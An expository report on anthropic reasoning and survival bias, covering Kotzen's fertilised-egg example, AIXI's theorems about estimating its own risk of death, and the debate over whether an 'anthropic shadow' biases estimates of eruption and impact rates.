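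Nobody can do this to a person who did not exist before the danger. In Kotzen's example of such a case, doctors put the egg from which you grew into a dish just after fertilisation, then either stored it carefully or threw it around the laboratory. Suppose the two were equally likely and one egg in a thousand would have survived the rough treatment. Counting your existence as evidence makes you 99.9% confident that the doctors were careful, while taking it as given from the start leaves you at 50%. Kotzen thinks it obvious that your existence favours careful doctors, and he concludes that coming to exist is no different from surviving an ordeal.

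To do the calculation you need a prior that you never held. This is a form of the problem of old evidence. You have always known that you exist, so your actual probability for your existence is one under any hypothesis, and it is hard to see how that fact could now support anything. Kotzen uses the objective chance that the egg would survive, whatever anyone now knows. *Fine-Tuning and Confirmation Theory* follows the philosophers of science Colin Howson and Peter Urbach in using a hypothetical prior, roughly the one you would have had without the old evidence. It adds that the evidence to set aside is sometimes your own existence.

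Such a prior is less strange than it sounds. Suppose the shock of the volley wipes the prisoner's memory, and he then reads about his trial and the squad in the prison files. He can reconstruct the opinion he held that morning, and it would be odd if losing his memory lowered his probability from 99.99% to 1%. With the egg, you can reason from what someone in the laboratory knew at the time. A nurse who watched that egg survive would have become more confident that the doctors were careful.

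But a rebuilt prior has one weakness, which appears when there are many eggs. Suppose the laboratory held a million eggs, the doctors treated them all alike, and rough treatment would leave one in a million alive. The prior for careful treatment is 1%. You grew from egg number 417,203, and you don't know whether any other egg survived.

You could reason that this particular egg was certain to survive careful treatment and had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving careless treatment. Your confidence that the doctors were careful then rises from 1% to 99.99%. Or you could reason that you would have found yourself to be one survivor or another, so the number on your egg doesn't matter and you have learned only that at least one egg survived. The chance of that was about 63% even with careless doctors, so your confidence that they were careful rises only to about 1.6%.

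We get the second answer by treating you as a random draw from the people who grew from those eggs. Bostrom defends this general kind of reasoning in his thesis, where he calls it the Self-Sampling Assumption, though the result depends on which people we include in the draw. He makes a similar point about life on Earth. If life would have arisen somewhere whether it is common or rare on planets like ours, we can't learn from its existence here which it is. But its existence does count against a hypothesis on which there would probably have been no life anywhere. He notes that other philosophers disagree, because they think the fact to be explained is that life arose on this planet in particular.

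The two ways of reasoning agree when there is only one egg, because "this egg survived" and "some egg survived" are then the same fact. They also agree when a million squads fire at a million prisoners under a single order, if each prisoner formed an opinion beforehand. Each prisoner could identify himself before the shots, so a survivor learns that he in particular lived. Someone who exists only because the outcome was survival had no earlier moment at which to identify himself, so he needs some other way to decide which of the two facts is his evidence.

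## AIXI in an environment that can kill it

AIXI weighs every hypothesis that a computer program can express, whereas the agents so far weighed only a handful written down in advance. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence. It judges each program by its simplicity and by how well it has predicted events so far, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers can prove theorems about it, and Martin and colleagues proved several on what it comes to believe about its own death. The storm example, the analysis of what Theorem 11 covers, and any worked numbers in this section without a named source are this report's own.

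### The hypotheses

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes the agent's actions and random coin flips as input and outputs an observation and a reward at each step. The probability of a record of observations under a hypothesis is the chance that the program's output begins with that record.

AIXI gives each hypothesis a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. This is the Solomonoff prior. AIXI extends Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction to an agent that acts. It predicts with a mixture, the weighted sum of all its hypotheses, and revises the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive.

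Some programs stop producing output. A program gives the earlier probabilities of 45% to a red light and 45% to a green one if 10% of coin-flip sequences send it into an endless loop and the rest are split equally between the lights. Mathematicians call a probability assignment that can fall short of one in this way a semimeasure. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's thesis, defines it by two conditions. The empty record has a probability of at most one, and every record is at least as probable as all its one-step extensions put together. The shortfall at a given step is the semimeasure loss:

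loss = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of the possible next observations)

In the example the loss is 10%.

As Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probabilities and which compute probabilities that add up to less than one. AIXI therefore has to include both kinds, so its own predictions add up to less than one from the start, even in a world where the observations never stop.

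### Reading the loss as death

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, mention that the loss can be interpreted as the chance that the environment might end or that the agent might die. They regard semimeasures mainly as a technical trick and say that nothing depends on which interpretation is used.

Martin and colleagues take the second interpretation literally. They define death as the point when no observation comes back, so the probability that an agent dies at a step is the true environment's loss at that step. AIXI doesn't know the true environment, so it estimates the risk using the loss of its mixture, which is the average of its hypotheses' losses, weighted by the current probability it assigns to each.

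They also prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, this kind of death has the same value as staying forever in a state with zero reward. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if rewards are positive and seek it if they are all negative.

The two kinds of death have the same value, but an agent stuck in the zero-reward state keeps receiving observations and could conclude from them that the deadly hypothesis was right.

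### The odds of the deadly hypothesis

Let D be the true environment, which can kill the agent, and let S be its safe counterpart, which for AIXI is the normalised version of D. If L is D's loss at a step, S divides D's probabilities at that step by their sum, 1 − L. The likelihood ratio of D against S for a survived step is therefore 1 − L, or one minus the death risk, as before. After n survived steps with losses L₁ to Lₙ, this gives

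posterior odds of D against S = prior odds × (1 − L₁) × (1 − L₂) × … × (1 − Lₙ)

No factor is greater than one, so the odds never rise on any history. This is Theorem 10 of Martin and colleagues. If the agent survives crossing a road at a risk of 0.001 and climbing a rock face at a risk of 0.2, the odds fall to 0.999 × 0.8, or about 80%, of their earlier value. If the risk is the same at every step, the formula reduces to the one for the agent with a constant risk.

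The theorem assumes that both D and S are among the agent's hypotheses. For AIXI this is a mild assumption, because normalising a computable environment produces another computable environment. But the assumption doesn't always hold, because AIXI's hypotheses are the lower semicomputable environments, whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below with no way to tell how close the approximation is. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of AIXI* that Solomonoff's mixture belongs to this class but its normalised version does not.

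AIXI's prior odds depend on how many bits each hypothesis takes to specify. If the program for S consists of the program for D plus 20 bits of instructions for normalising it, the prior favours D by about a million to one. With a death risk of 0.1 per step, the agent must survive 132 steps to cancel that advantage, and its chance of doing so is about one in a million. But S may well be simpler than D. A program for a fair red-or-green light needs fewer bits than a program for the same light with a 10% risk of death, since the second must also specify the risk. The prior then favours S before AIXI has observed anything.

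Theorem 10 concerns only the ratio between AIXI's beliefs in D and S, so its belief in D can still rise. Suppose AIXI gives 98% to a harmless world where red and green lights are equally likely, 1% to a D in which surviving agents see red 90% of the time and the death risk is 0.01 per step, and 1% to the S that matches this D. After ten red lights in a row, its belief in D, and so in its own mortality, rises from 1% to about 42%, because D predicted the lights much better than the harmless world did. Its belief in S rises slightly more, to about 46%, because S gives red the same 90% chance with no risk of death.

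### AIXI's estimate in the long run

Martin and colleagues prove two further theorems about the estimated risk itself.

Theorem 9 assumes that the true environment is computable and safe, meaning that it has no loss on any history. AIXI starts with a positive estimate of its risk of death, but in such an environment the estimate tends to zero with probability one, for any sequence of actions. This is because AIXI's predictions converge to those of any computable probability measure that generates its observations, and a measure's predictions add up to one, which leaves no probability for death.

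Theorem 11 assumes that the true environment D is computable and risky, that S is also among the hypotheses, and that the agent uses the Solomonoff prior. The conclusion is again that, for any sequence of actions, AIXI's estimated risk of death tends to zero with probability one.

The proof compares AIXI's predictions with those of S, not D. It adds up the squared differences over all steps and averages the total over the records that D produces. D never gives a record a higher probability than S does, which Leike's thesis proves by induction on the length of the record. So the average can't exceed the one we would get if S had produced the records. An established bound for Solomonoff's method caps that second average at K(S) × ln 2, where K(S) is the complexity of S. The total can be finite only if the squared differences shrink to zero, so AIXI's predictions must approach those of S.

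Martin and colleagues note that the proof relies on the Solomonoff prior and conclude that the result doesn't apply to Bayesian agents in general. Whether S is among the agent's hypotheses seems to matter more. If an agent gives S any positive prior weight w, the same argument holds with a cap of ln(1/w). If it gives S no weight, as with the earlier agent that never considered a risk below 1%, its estimate can level off above zero.

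### What "with probability one" covers

Theorem 11 concerns a limit over infinitely many steps, and in a dangerous world an agent may have no chance of living that long. The theorem therefore does not show that AIXI ends up sure of its survival in every world, however dangerous, although it appears to and the paper describes it that way.

Wyeth and Hutter show that a semimeasure that gives the empty record a probability of one corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over all finite and infinite records. The probability that a record ends at a given point is the probability that the semimeasure loses at that point. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) interprets semimeasures the same way. If this loss is interpreted as death, a finite record is a life that ended, and an infinite record is one that never ends.

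Suppose D has a death risk of 0.1 at every step. Then the set of all infinite records has probability zero. Theorem 11 remains true, because AIXI's estimate tends to zero on every infinite record outside some set of probability zero. But that set can include every infinite record, so it is also true, in the same sense, that the estimate tends to one.

The proof weights the error at each step by the share of agents still alive, which is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. These shares add up to 10. The error at each step is a sum of squared differences and is at most 2, so the weighted total can't exceed 20, however badly AIXI predicts. We therefore can't infer from a finite total whether its predictions improve.

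The theorem does have content if the agent has some chance of living for ever. Suppose the death risk is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. Half of all agents then live for ever, and with probability one AIXI's estimated risk tends to zero for those that do. But the true risk also tends to zero. This holds in general, because an agent can have a positive chance of surviving an endless series of risks only if those risks have a finite sum, which requires them to shrink to zero. So whenever Theorem 11 isn't empty, AIXI's estimate is correct in the limit. The alarming case would be a danger that stays high while the estimate vanishes, but the agent then has zero chance of living for ever, so the theorem guarantees nothing about its estimate.

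Suppose the death risk doesn't depend on what the agent has observed. Death then removes the same share of every kind of record, so the records of agents still alive after a finite number of steps, n, are distributed just as S would have produced them. Among those survivors, AIXI's estimated risks over the n steps add up to at most K(S) × ln 2 on average, however large n is. If the danger is constant, the sum of the true risks keeps growing with n, so AIXI must eventually underestimate its danger.

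This guarantee applies only once the true risks add up to more than K(S) × ln 2. The chance of surviving that much danger is less than 2^(−K(S)), which is about one in 10^301 if S takes 1,000 bits to specify. The shift described in Theorem 10 can happen much sooner. Only the difference in complexity between D and S matters for the odds between them, so if that difference is small, a few dozen lucky steps are enough to move AIXI from one to the other.

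### Storms

The result for finite lives assumed that the danger doesn't depend on what the agent has observed. Suppose instead that it depends on the weather, which the agent records each day, and that storms and calm are equally likely. The agent always survives a calm day but survives a storm with probability 0.1. Its chance of surviving a day is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55, and its chance of surviving 22 days is about one in 515,000.

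The safe counterpart S removes the deaths and leaves the weather alone, so it predicts storms on half of all days. But long survivors have not seen storms on half of their days. The chance that a day is stormy and the agent lives through it is 0.05, while the chance that a day is calm and the agent lives through it is 0.5. Storms therefore make up 0.05/0.55, or 1/11, of the days that a long survivor has behind it. (This leaves out the present day, whose danger still lies ahead.)

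Now consider a simple third hypothesis, M, on which the climate is mild and safe. Storms come on one day in 11 and never kill anyone. A typical survivor of 22 days has recorded two storms. The three hypotheses give these probabilities to its exact record, including its survival:

| Hypothesis | Chance of a storm | Chance of death after a storm | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, deadly (true) | 1/2 | 0.9 | 2.4 × 10^-9 |
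| S, safe counterpart of D | 1/2 | 0 | 2.4 × 10^-7 |
| M, mild and safe | 1/11 | 0 | 1.2 × 10^-3 |

Theorem 10 holds. Each storm the agent survived divided the odds of D against S by ten, so after two storms they have fallen a hundredfold. But S predicts far too many storms, and the record is about 5,000 times less probable under S than under M.

The evidence favors M over D by a factor of about 515,000, which is one divided by the chance, under D, of surviving 22 days. This factor doesn't depend on the number of storms. D gives a survived storm a probability of 0.05, against M's 1/11, and gives a calm day 0.5, against M's 10/11. In both cases D's probability is 0.55 times M's, so each day the agent survives multiplies the odds of D against M by 0.55.

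M is computable and takes few bits to specify, so AIXI gives it a reasonable prior weight. If AIXI lives long enough, it will come to predict with M or something very like it. Theorem 9 implies that, on records typical of M, AIXI's estimated risk of death tends to zero. A long-surviving AIXI therefore becomes sure of its safety, as Theorem 11 suggests, but its predictions don't approach those of S, contrary to the proof. It ends up believing that storms are rare and harmless, when they are common and usually fatal.

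The agent briefly receives evidence against this belief. When a new storm arrives, the odds of D against M rise 5.5-fold, because the storm had a probability of 1/2 under D and only 1/11 under M. If the agent survives to the next day, the odds fall tenfold. But nine times in ten it dies, so most of the agents that had rightly become more worried are dead before they can act on it.

This depends on the agent recording the storm before the storm can kill it. If death came first, D would assign probabilities of 0.05 to recording a storm, 0.5 to recording calm and 0.45 to death. Normalising the first two gives 1/11 and 10/11, and S would be the same hypothesis as M.

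The agent's conclusions from the storms also depend on how it conditions on its survival. If it does so one day at a time, the odds between D and S never change. If it conditions on having survived all 22 days at once, D gives its record a probability of 1.2 × 10^-3, the same as M, and the odds of D against S rise about 5,000-fold. They rise because an agent that survived under D would probably have seen few storms, and this agent did see few. It still can't tell D from M, because M predicts exactly the weather that survivors of D remember.

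Leike and Hutter describe the measure mixture, a version of Solomonoff's mixture that takes this kind of conditioning to its limit by keeping only programs that produce output forever. D would contribute nothing to it, since nobody survives the storms forever. An agent using this mixture would be certain from the start that its observations will never end.

### The cliff

The theorems about AIXI's estimated risk cover only the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a cliff. At each step the agent can stay where it is, which is perfectly safe, or jump, which is certain to kill it. AIXI never jumps, so, they write, it "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." D has no loss while the agent stays put, so every factor in the formula for the odds is one, and the odds of D against S remain at the prior.

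So AIXI can keep believing it is mortal as long as it never tests that belief. Strictly, S is undefined for a jump that is certain to kill, because normalising would mean dividing zero by zero. If the jump kills 99% of the time, S is defined, and surviving one jump would cut the odds of D a hundredfold.

It is less clear that AIXI would never jump. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative and some other action has positive expected value. But AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to infer what a jump does. It might jump if it gave enough weight to hypotheses in which jumping is safe and well rewarded.

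Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 ends the interaction half the time, before any reward arrives, and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1, and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so an agent that knows the environment takes action 1.

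Now suppose the agent isn't sure whether action 2 is perilous or safe. If it is safe, always taking it is worth 2. The agent should take it whenever its probability for the peril is below 75%, so a difference of two percentage points in the prior can decide whether it ever does. An agent that starts at 76% for the peril takes action 1 for ever, and still gives the peril 76% after a million steps. An agent that starts at 74% takes action 2, and if it is alive after five steps, its probability for the peril has fallen to about 8%. If the peril is real, the agent had one chance in 32 of surviving that long.

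Leike and Hutter show that AIXI may avoid a danger that doesn't exist. For any computable policy, however silly, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that gives most of its weight to an environment that looks ordinary while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. While the agent conforms, this environment and the ordinary mixture assign the same probabilities to what it observes, so its belief in the threatening environment never changes. In one version, the agent gives that environment a probability of about 91%, and always conforms as long as it expects doing so to bring an average reward above 0.1. Zero reward forever isn't death, but AIXI values the two equally, and it can't learn from experience that the threat is false because it never deviates.

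AIXI can also avoid fatal actions because of how its goal is defined. Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever. Leike and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. One gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, and the other gives a tiny reward, say 0.01, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the original definition, an agent that knows this takes the 0.01. Martin and colleagues' definition counts rewards earned before death in full, so their agent would take the 1.

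### Whether the loss is about death at all

Wyeth and Hutter question the interpretation the theorems rest on. They know of no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. AIXI's mixture has a loss because nobody can filter out the programs that stop producing output, and a program can get stuck in a loop for reasons unrelated to danger to the agent.

They propose that the loss may instead express ignorance. On this reading, a semimeasure stands for the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Researchers call this a credal set. In the example of the lights, the missing 10% could belong to red, to green or partly to each, so the probability of red is somewhere between 45% and 55%, and the agent has no view about where.

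Wyeth and Hutter study an agent that judges each plan by the least favourable distribution in its credal set. If zero is the lowest possible reward, the least favourable assumption about the missing probability is that the agent gets zero reward from then on. This has the same value as death, so the agent's choices don't depend on which interpretation we adopt.

In the perilous environment, the two readings of the loss lead to different actions because the lowest reward is 1. An agent that reads the loss as ignorance assumes that, at worst, it will get 1 at every later step. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, compared with 1 for always taking action 1, so this agent takes action 2 every time. An agent that reads the loss as death never does. If the exchange really does end half the time, the first agent will soon be dead. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter. They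 say that ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a well-motivated way to normalise the mixture instead. The drawback here is that an agent with a normalised mixture gives death a probability of zero at every step.

Theorem 10 is algebra, so their objection leaves it true but makes it unsurprising. A hypothesis that leaves 10% of its probability unassigned *should* lose probability relative to one that makes the same predictions and assigns all of it. On their interpretation, Theorem 9 becomes the reassuring result that AIXI's ignorance fades in a computable world that never stops producing observations. The cliff example still applies in a changed form, in which AIXI never finds out what happens after a jump because it never jumps.

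Theorem 11 applies only if the true environment has a loss, which means that the agent's observations can stop and the agent is mortal. In that case the theorem holds, with the limits described above, whatever we call the loss in AIXI's mixture.

The objection is strongest against the idea that AIXI starts with an estimate of its own mortality. Its initial loss depends on how many short programs get stuck, and therefore on the computer language in which we measure their length. That number has no obvious connection to how dangerous the world is. But some programs do describe a world that kills the agent, and they produce no more output once it is dead. For those hypotheses, the loss is a death risk by design, and each risk the agent survives still lowers their odds relative to their safe counterparts.

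## Estimating eruption rates from the record of a planet that survived

In the storm example, AIXI came to believe that storms were rare because most of the records with many storms had ended early. Geologists may face the same problem. They estimate how often huge volcanoes erupt or asteroids strike by counting traces of past events, but they can do this only on a planet where none of those events killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that such estimates are therefore too low. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that no present observer could find in the record, because they would have left no observers. Thomas accepts that there are such catastrophes but denies that they bias the estimates. Calculations in this section without a named source are this report's own.

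### The model

In the simplest version of the model, a catastrophe happens with chance P during some stretch of the past, and the human line survives it with chance Q. If there is no catastrophe, the line survives for certain. Since we are here, either nothing happened, which has probability 1 − P, or a catastrophe happened and our ancestors survived it, which has probability PQ. Bayes' rule gives

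P(catastrophe, given that we are here) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues divide P by this figure to get what they call the overconfidence parameter:

overconfidence = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

Ćirković and colleagues use the example of an eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra, which happened about 74,000 years ago and may have reduced humanity to around 1,000 people. Suppose such an eruption has an even chance of happening in any million years (P = 0.5), and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1). The probability that one happened in a particular million years, given that we are here, is then 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. P is 5.5 times as large, so they conclude that "the actual probability of such an event is 5.5 times our initial estimate". For very rare catastrophes the factor approaches 1/Q, which here is ten.

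The chance of a fatal eruption in the next million years is P × (1 − Q). If we find traces of an eruption in one out of every 11 such periods and take that fraction as P, the chance is about 8%. If we first correct the fraction by multiplying it by 5.5, the chance is 45%.

"Anthropic Shadow" expects the bias in hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, whose frequency is uncertain enough, and that we know mainly from traces on Earth. It lists asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and very strong solar flares. Evidence from elsewhere, such as the rate of supernovae in other galaxies, reduces the bias. The Moon's craters are of limited use because scientists can't yet date enough of them precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusually heavy bombardment about four billion years ago.

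As Q approaches zero, the overconfidence parameter grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues infer that the historical record is not a reliable guide to the probability of an event that no human could survive. Similarly, an agent that conditions on its survival can learn nothing about its risk of death from its long record.

### Why the two effects cancel

Thomas tests the argument on a planet where a supervolcano may erupt before each generation. The chance of an eruption is P each time, and life survives each eruption with chance Q. Jack belongs to the nth generation. He knows Q and finds from the geological record that eruptions came before a fraction f of the generations so far. None was fatal, or he wouldn't be there. Thomas thinks Jack should conclude that P is close to f, provided the record is long enough. He makes three claims:

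1. The long survival of life is evidence that P is low.
2. Given that life survived, the observed frequency is evidence for a P higher than f.
3. Together, the two effects leave Jack with an estimate close to f.

Suppose Jack belongs to generation 22, Q is 0.1 and he finds traces of two eruptions. The observed frequency is 1/11, which is what we would expect a survivor to find if P were 1/2. So we can compare P = 1/2 with P = 1/11.

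If P is 1/2, the chance that life lasts through all 22 intervals is 0.55^22, or about one in 515,000. If P is 1/11, the chance is about 15%. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 79,000 to 1. Among planets that survive, though, two eruptions in 22 intervals are more typical of the higher rate. Survivors have an eruption in one interval in 11, on average, if P is 1/2, and in one in 101 if P is 1/11.

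| Evidence | Rate it favours | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived 22 intervals | 1/11 | 79,000 to 1 |
| Two eruptions, given survival | 1/2 | 15 to 1 |
| Both together | 1/11 | 5,150 to 1 |

The last figure is exactly what Jack would get if he tossed a coin 22 times, saw two heads, and compared a chance of heads of 1/11 with a chance of 1/2. The algebra shows why. For a particular sequence of n intervals with k eruptions, the probability of the sequence and of surviving it is

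P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The first two factors are the ordinary formula for coin tosses. The third is the chance of surviving k eruptions, which does not depend on P. Once Jack knows how many eruptions there were, learning that none was fatal gives him no further information about how often they happen.

This also follows from the more general model in the 2010 paper, which considers N possible disasters. Each happens with probability α and, if it happens, kills all observers with probability β. The probability of surviving and seeing k disasters contains the same coin-toss factors, α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k). With the uniform prior that Ćirković and colleagues adopt, the average estimate of α is (k + 1)/(N + 2), which does not depend on β. In their example of two disasters out of four, the estimate is 1/2, the same as the observed frequency.

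### What the factor of 5.5 measures

The arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 is correct. If we know that P is 1/2, we should expect a surviving planet's record to show eruptions at only 1/11 of intervals. But Jack knows the frequency and wants to infer P from it, which is a different question.

Thomas says that someone who confuses the two commits base-rate neglect, the mistake of looking only at the latest evidence and forgetting how probable each hypothesis was beforehand. In his example, a sick person has less than a 1% chance of testing negative on a medical test. A negative result is strong evidence of health, but a patient who was almost certainly ill before the test may still be ill. If the odds of illness were 1,000 to 1 and the negative result cuts them by a factor of 100, they are still 10 to 1.

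In Jack's case, the frequency of eruptions corresponds to the test result. Given that Jack survived, the frequency by itself points to P = 1/2. But his survival had already made such a high rate very improbable, and a longer record strengthens both effects. Thomas suggests learning the facts in the opposite order. If Jack learns the frequency first, it points to P = 1/11, and then learning that no eruption was fatal does not change his estimate.

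Suppose there are a million planets with an eruption rate of P = 1/2 and a million with P = 1/11. About two of the high-rate planets survive 22 intervals, and their inhabitants will on average badly underestimate their danger. About 153,000 of the low-rate planets survive. Among survivors with exactly two eruptions on record, we should expect about 2,800 low-rate planets and only about half a high-rate planet. Someone who finds such a record and multiplies the observed frequency by 5.5 will therefore nearly always be wrong.

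As with the mortal and immortal agents, the count depends on the mix of planets. If every planet had P = 1/2, the two survivors would both be in more danger than their records suggested. We would then need a reason to expect a high rate before looking at the record to justify correcting the estimate, and that reason belongs in the prior.

### When part of the record is missing

The cancellation also applies when the chance of survival depends on the size and date of each impact. For example, observers might have time to evolve after an impact 60 million years ago, but not after the same impact a million years ago. As long as the true rate affects survival only through the impacts that actually happened, our survival adds no evidence about the rate once we have a full list of those impacts.

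Real records have gaps, and the gaps make survival informative. Suppose Jack can read 22 intervals, with two eruptions, but erosion has destroyed the record of another 22. He knows that life also survived the missing intervals, and a long run of eruptions there would probably have ended it. The rate that best explains all his evidence is now about one eruption in 21 intervals, down from one in 11. So in this case Jack should estimate a rate below the frequency he observes, whereas the anthropic shadow argument implies a rate above it.

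This assumes he knows how deadly eruptions are. If he doesn't, he must also estimate Q, a problem that comes up again with near misses.

### Eruptions that always kill

If Q is zero, Jack can be sure there have been no eruptions without looking at any rocks. He is then in the same situation as the earlier agent, who had an unknown but constant risk of death.

Thomas compares him to someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row. That person should be confident that the chance of heads is close to zero. The observed frequency of zero is still probably an underestimate, because the chance can't be lower than zero and may well be higher, and this has nothing to do with observers.

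How much Jack learns depends on the length of his record. *Datasets that change the odds you exist* gives an example with a short record. Someone in October 1962 estimates a 4% chance each year of a crisis as severe as the one over Cuba, and a 25% chance that such a crisis leads to nuclear war, which makes the risk of war 1% a year. Then 62 years pass without a nuclear war. The chance of this is about 54% if the risk is 1% a year and about 94% if it is 0.1%, so the quiet years favour the lower risk by less than two to one. This evidence is weak only because 62 years is too short to distinguish well between risks this low.

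### A sky that stays blue

Two years before Thomas's paper, Toby Crisford made much the same argument in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He imagines a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone but sometimes turn the sky permanently green. Inhabitants who see a blue sky can ignore its color and estimate the rate of catastrophes by counting those in their record. Planets with blue skies have had fewer catastrophes than average, which is a reason to think the record understates the rate. But a blue sky is also more likely if catastrophes are rare, and the two considerations cancel exactly.

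Crisford then asks whether it matters if a catastrophe kills the observers. In a comment, Jonas Moss argued that it does. A statistician with a bird's-eye view sees every planet and can use the ordinary likelihood. The inhabitants have what he called a worm's-eye view. If worms can't live under a green sky, they are certain to see a blue one, so they should use the probability of their record *given* a blue sky. Only the second of Thomas's effects then remains, and Jack would raise his estimate above the observed frequency.

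Crisford's answer uses two guns that look alike. One fires 999 times in 1,000, and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, aims it at himself, pulls the trigger and survives. He must then play again with either gun. If surviving taught him nothing, he should not care which he uses. But people who plan to keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who plan to switch have about one chance in 1,000, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once. Crisford compares this to two planets, one of which is known to have far more catastrophes than the other. Someone who evolved on one of them and ignored the fact that it had survived could move to the more dangerous one. Moss later withdrew his argument.

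Will Howard raised a similar objection in a forum discussion of Thomas's paper. He described a game in which a player draws balls from a jar, replacing each one, and loses if he draws a red one. After many rounds, the player can draw once more or accept a fixed 10% chance of losing. Everyone who gets that far has seen only green balls, so after enough rounds a Bayesian will always choose to draw, whatever the jar contains. Howard thought this irrational and suggested that the player keep to his prior.

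Suppose 5% of the balls are red in half of the jars and 20% in the other half. The average chance of drawing red is 12.5%, so a player who keeps to his prior takes the fixed 10% risk instead. But after 20 rounds of drawing, survivors with the safer jar outnumber those with the more dangerous one by 31 to 1. If they all draw again, only about one in 18 loses. Howard wrote a simulation of his own version, found that ordinary updating gave the best strategy, and changed his mind.

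### Jack and Jill

In the gun and jar examples, the players existed before the danger. Jack did not exist before the eruptions, and if one had been fatal, he would never have existed. Thomas deals with this difference by moving in small steps from an ordinary coin to Jack's case.

First, Jacob tosses a coin many times to estimate its chance of landing heads. Then he repeats this with his dog in the room. The dog sometimes barks when the coin lands heads, but this time it happens to stay quiet. The silence doesn't affect his estimate, because he has already counted the heads. Next comes Jill, Thomas's observer on Mars, who belongs to the same generation as Jack and studies the Earth's eruptions from a planet that is never in danger. In her case, eruptions correspond to heads and fatal eruptions to barks, but the number of people who ever live now depends on the outcome. Last comes Jack himself,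 who has the same information as Jill but exists only because of the outcome.

According to Thomas, Jack and Jill both have to infer that there were no fatal eruptions, and Jack does not know it from the start. They infer it from how the eruptions work and from the fact that there is an nth generation of Earthlings. Jack has also learned that he belongs to that generation, and before learning this he could have been in Jill's position.

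Once they share everything else they know, they differ only in who each of them is. Thomas still holds that this difference has no bearing on the eruption rate.

The comparison shows that Jack should agree with Jill, but not what Jill should think. As Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the discussion of Thomas's paper, a fatal eruption on Earth would have reduced the number of people in existence, which could affect Jill's estimate if the number of people matters to what an observer should believe. Thomas answers that, in ordinary circumstances, we should match our beliefs to known chances. If we know that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, we should expect heads with a probability of 50%, however many people would be created if it landed heads. He thinks it would be unfortunate if we had to settle questions about the evidential value of our own existence before we could assign a probability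 to a coin toss.

### Two ways of counting observers

Two principles do make the number of observers matter. Under the self-sampling assumption, which came up in the case of the million eggs, an observer reasons as if she were drawn at random from a group of observers called her reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, she treats her existence as evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers, in proportion to their number. A hypothesis with twice as many observers gets twice the weight before she considers any other evidence.

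A commenter called Trammell tested both in the same discussion, using a world that lasts one or two periods and has one observer in each. The world has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is not, it has a 50% chance of ending after the first period.

In the first period, an observer who uses self-indication gives the risky hypothesis 50%, and one who uses self-sampling gives it 60%, because a larger share of observers in risky worlds live in the first period. The self-sampling reasoning is a small version of the doomsday argument, that humanity will probably end fairly soon because otherwise we would be unusually early members of it. In the second period, both observers give the risky hypothesis one third, as ordinary updating does. An observer who learned nothing from survival would still give it 50%.

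Finnveden found that the agreement isn't always exact. He considered two planets with the same unknown risk, either 50% or 10%, each equally likely beforehand. An observer in the second period assigns the higher risk a probability of 38.5% under self-sampling and 35.7% under self-indication. With a very large number of planets, the self-sampling figure rises to about 41%. This difference resembles a small anthropic shadow, but surviving still makes the observer consider the higher risk less likely than before.

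### A line at generation 100

The difference between the principles can be larger when the line lasts longer. Suppose a line has one person in each generation and a chance h of dying out after each one. Someone finds she is in generation 100 and compares h = 0.001 with h = 0.1, which she had thought equally likely. The following figures are this report's own.

With ordinary updating, the likelihood of each hypothesis is the chance that the line survives its first 99 intervals, (1 − h)^99. This is about 91% for the lower risk and about one in 34,000 for the higher, so survival favours the lower risk by about 31,000 to 1.

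Self-sampling over all generations of the line needs another step. If the line lasts N generations in total, a randomly chosen member has a chance of 1/N of being in generation 100, provided N is at least 100. The likelihood is therefore the sum

Σ (1 − h)^(N − 1) × h × 1/N, for N = 100, 101, 102, and so on

This comes to about 0.0018 for the lower risk and 0.00000027 for the higher, so the lower risk is favoured by about 6,700 to 1. Self-indication multiplies each term by N, the number of people in the line, which cancels the 1/N and restores the ordinary ratio of 31,000 to 1.

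| Method | Odds in favour of h = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | 31,000 to 1 |
| Self-indication | 31,000 to 1 |
| Self-sampling, all generations, one line | 6,700 to 1 |
| Self-sampling, all generations, very many lines | 307 to 1 |
| Self-sampling, generation 100 only, very many lines | 1 to 1 |

The fourth row assumes very many lines with the same h. The odds fall further because lines last 1,000 generations on average at the lower risk and only ten at the higher. This makes belonging to generation 100 less typical at the lower risk than in the calculation for a single line.

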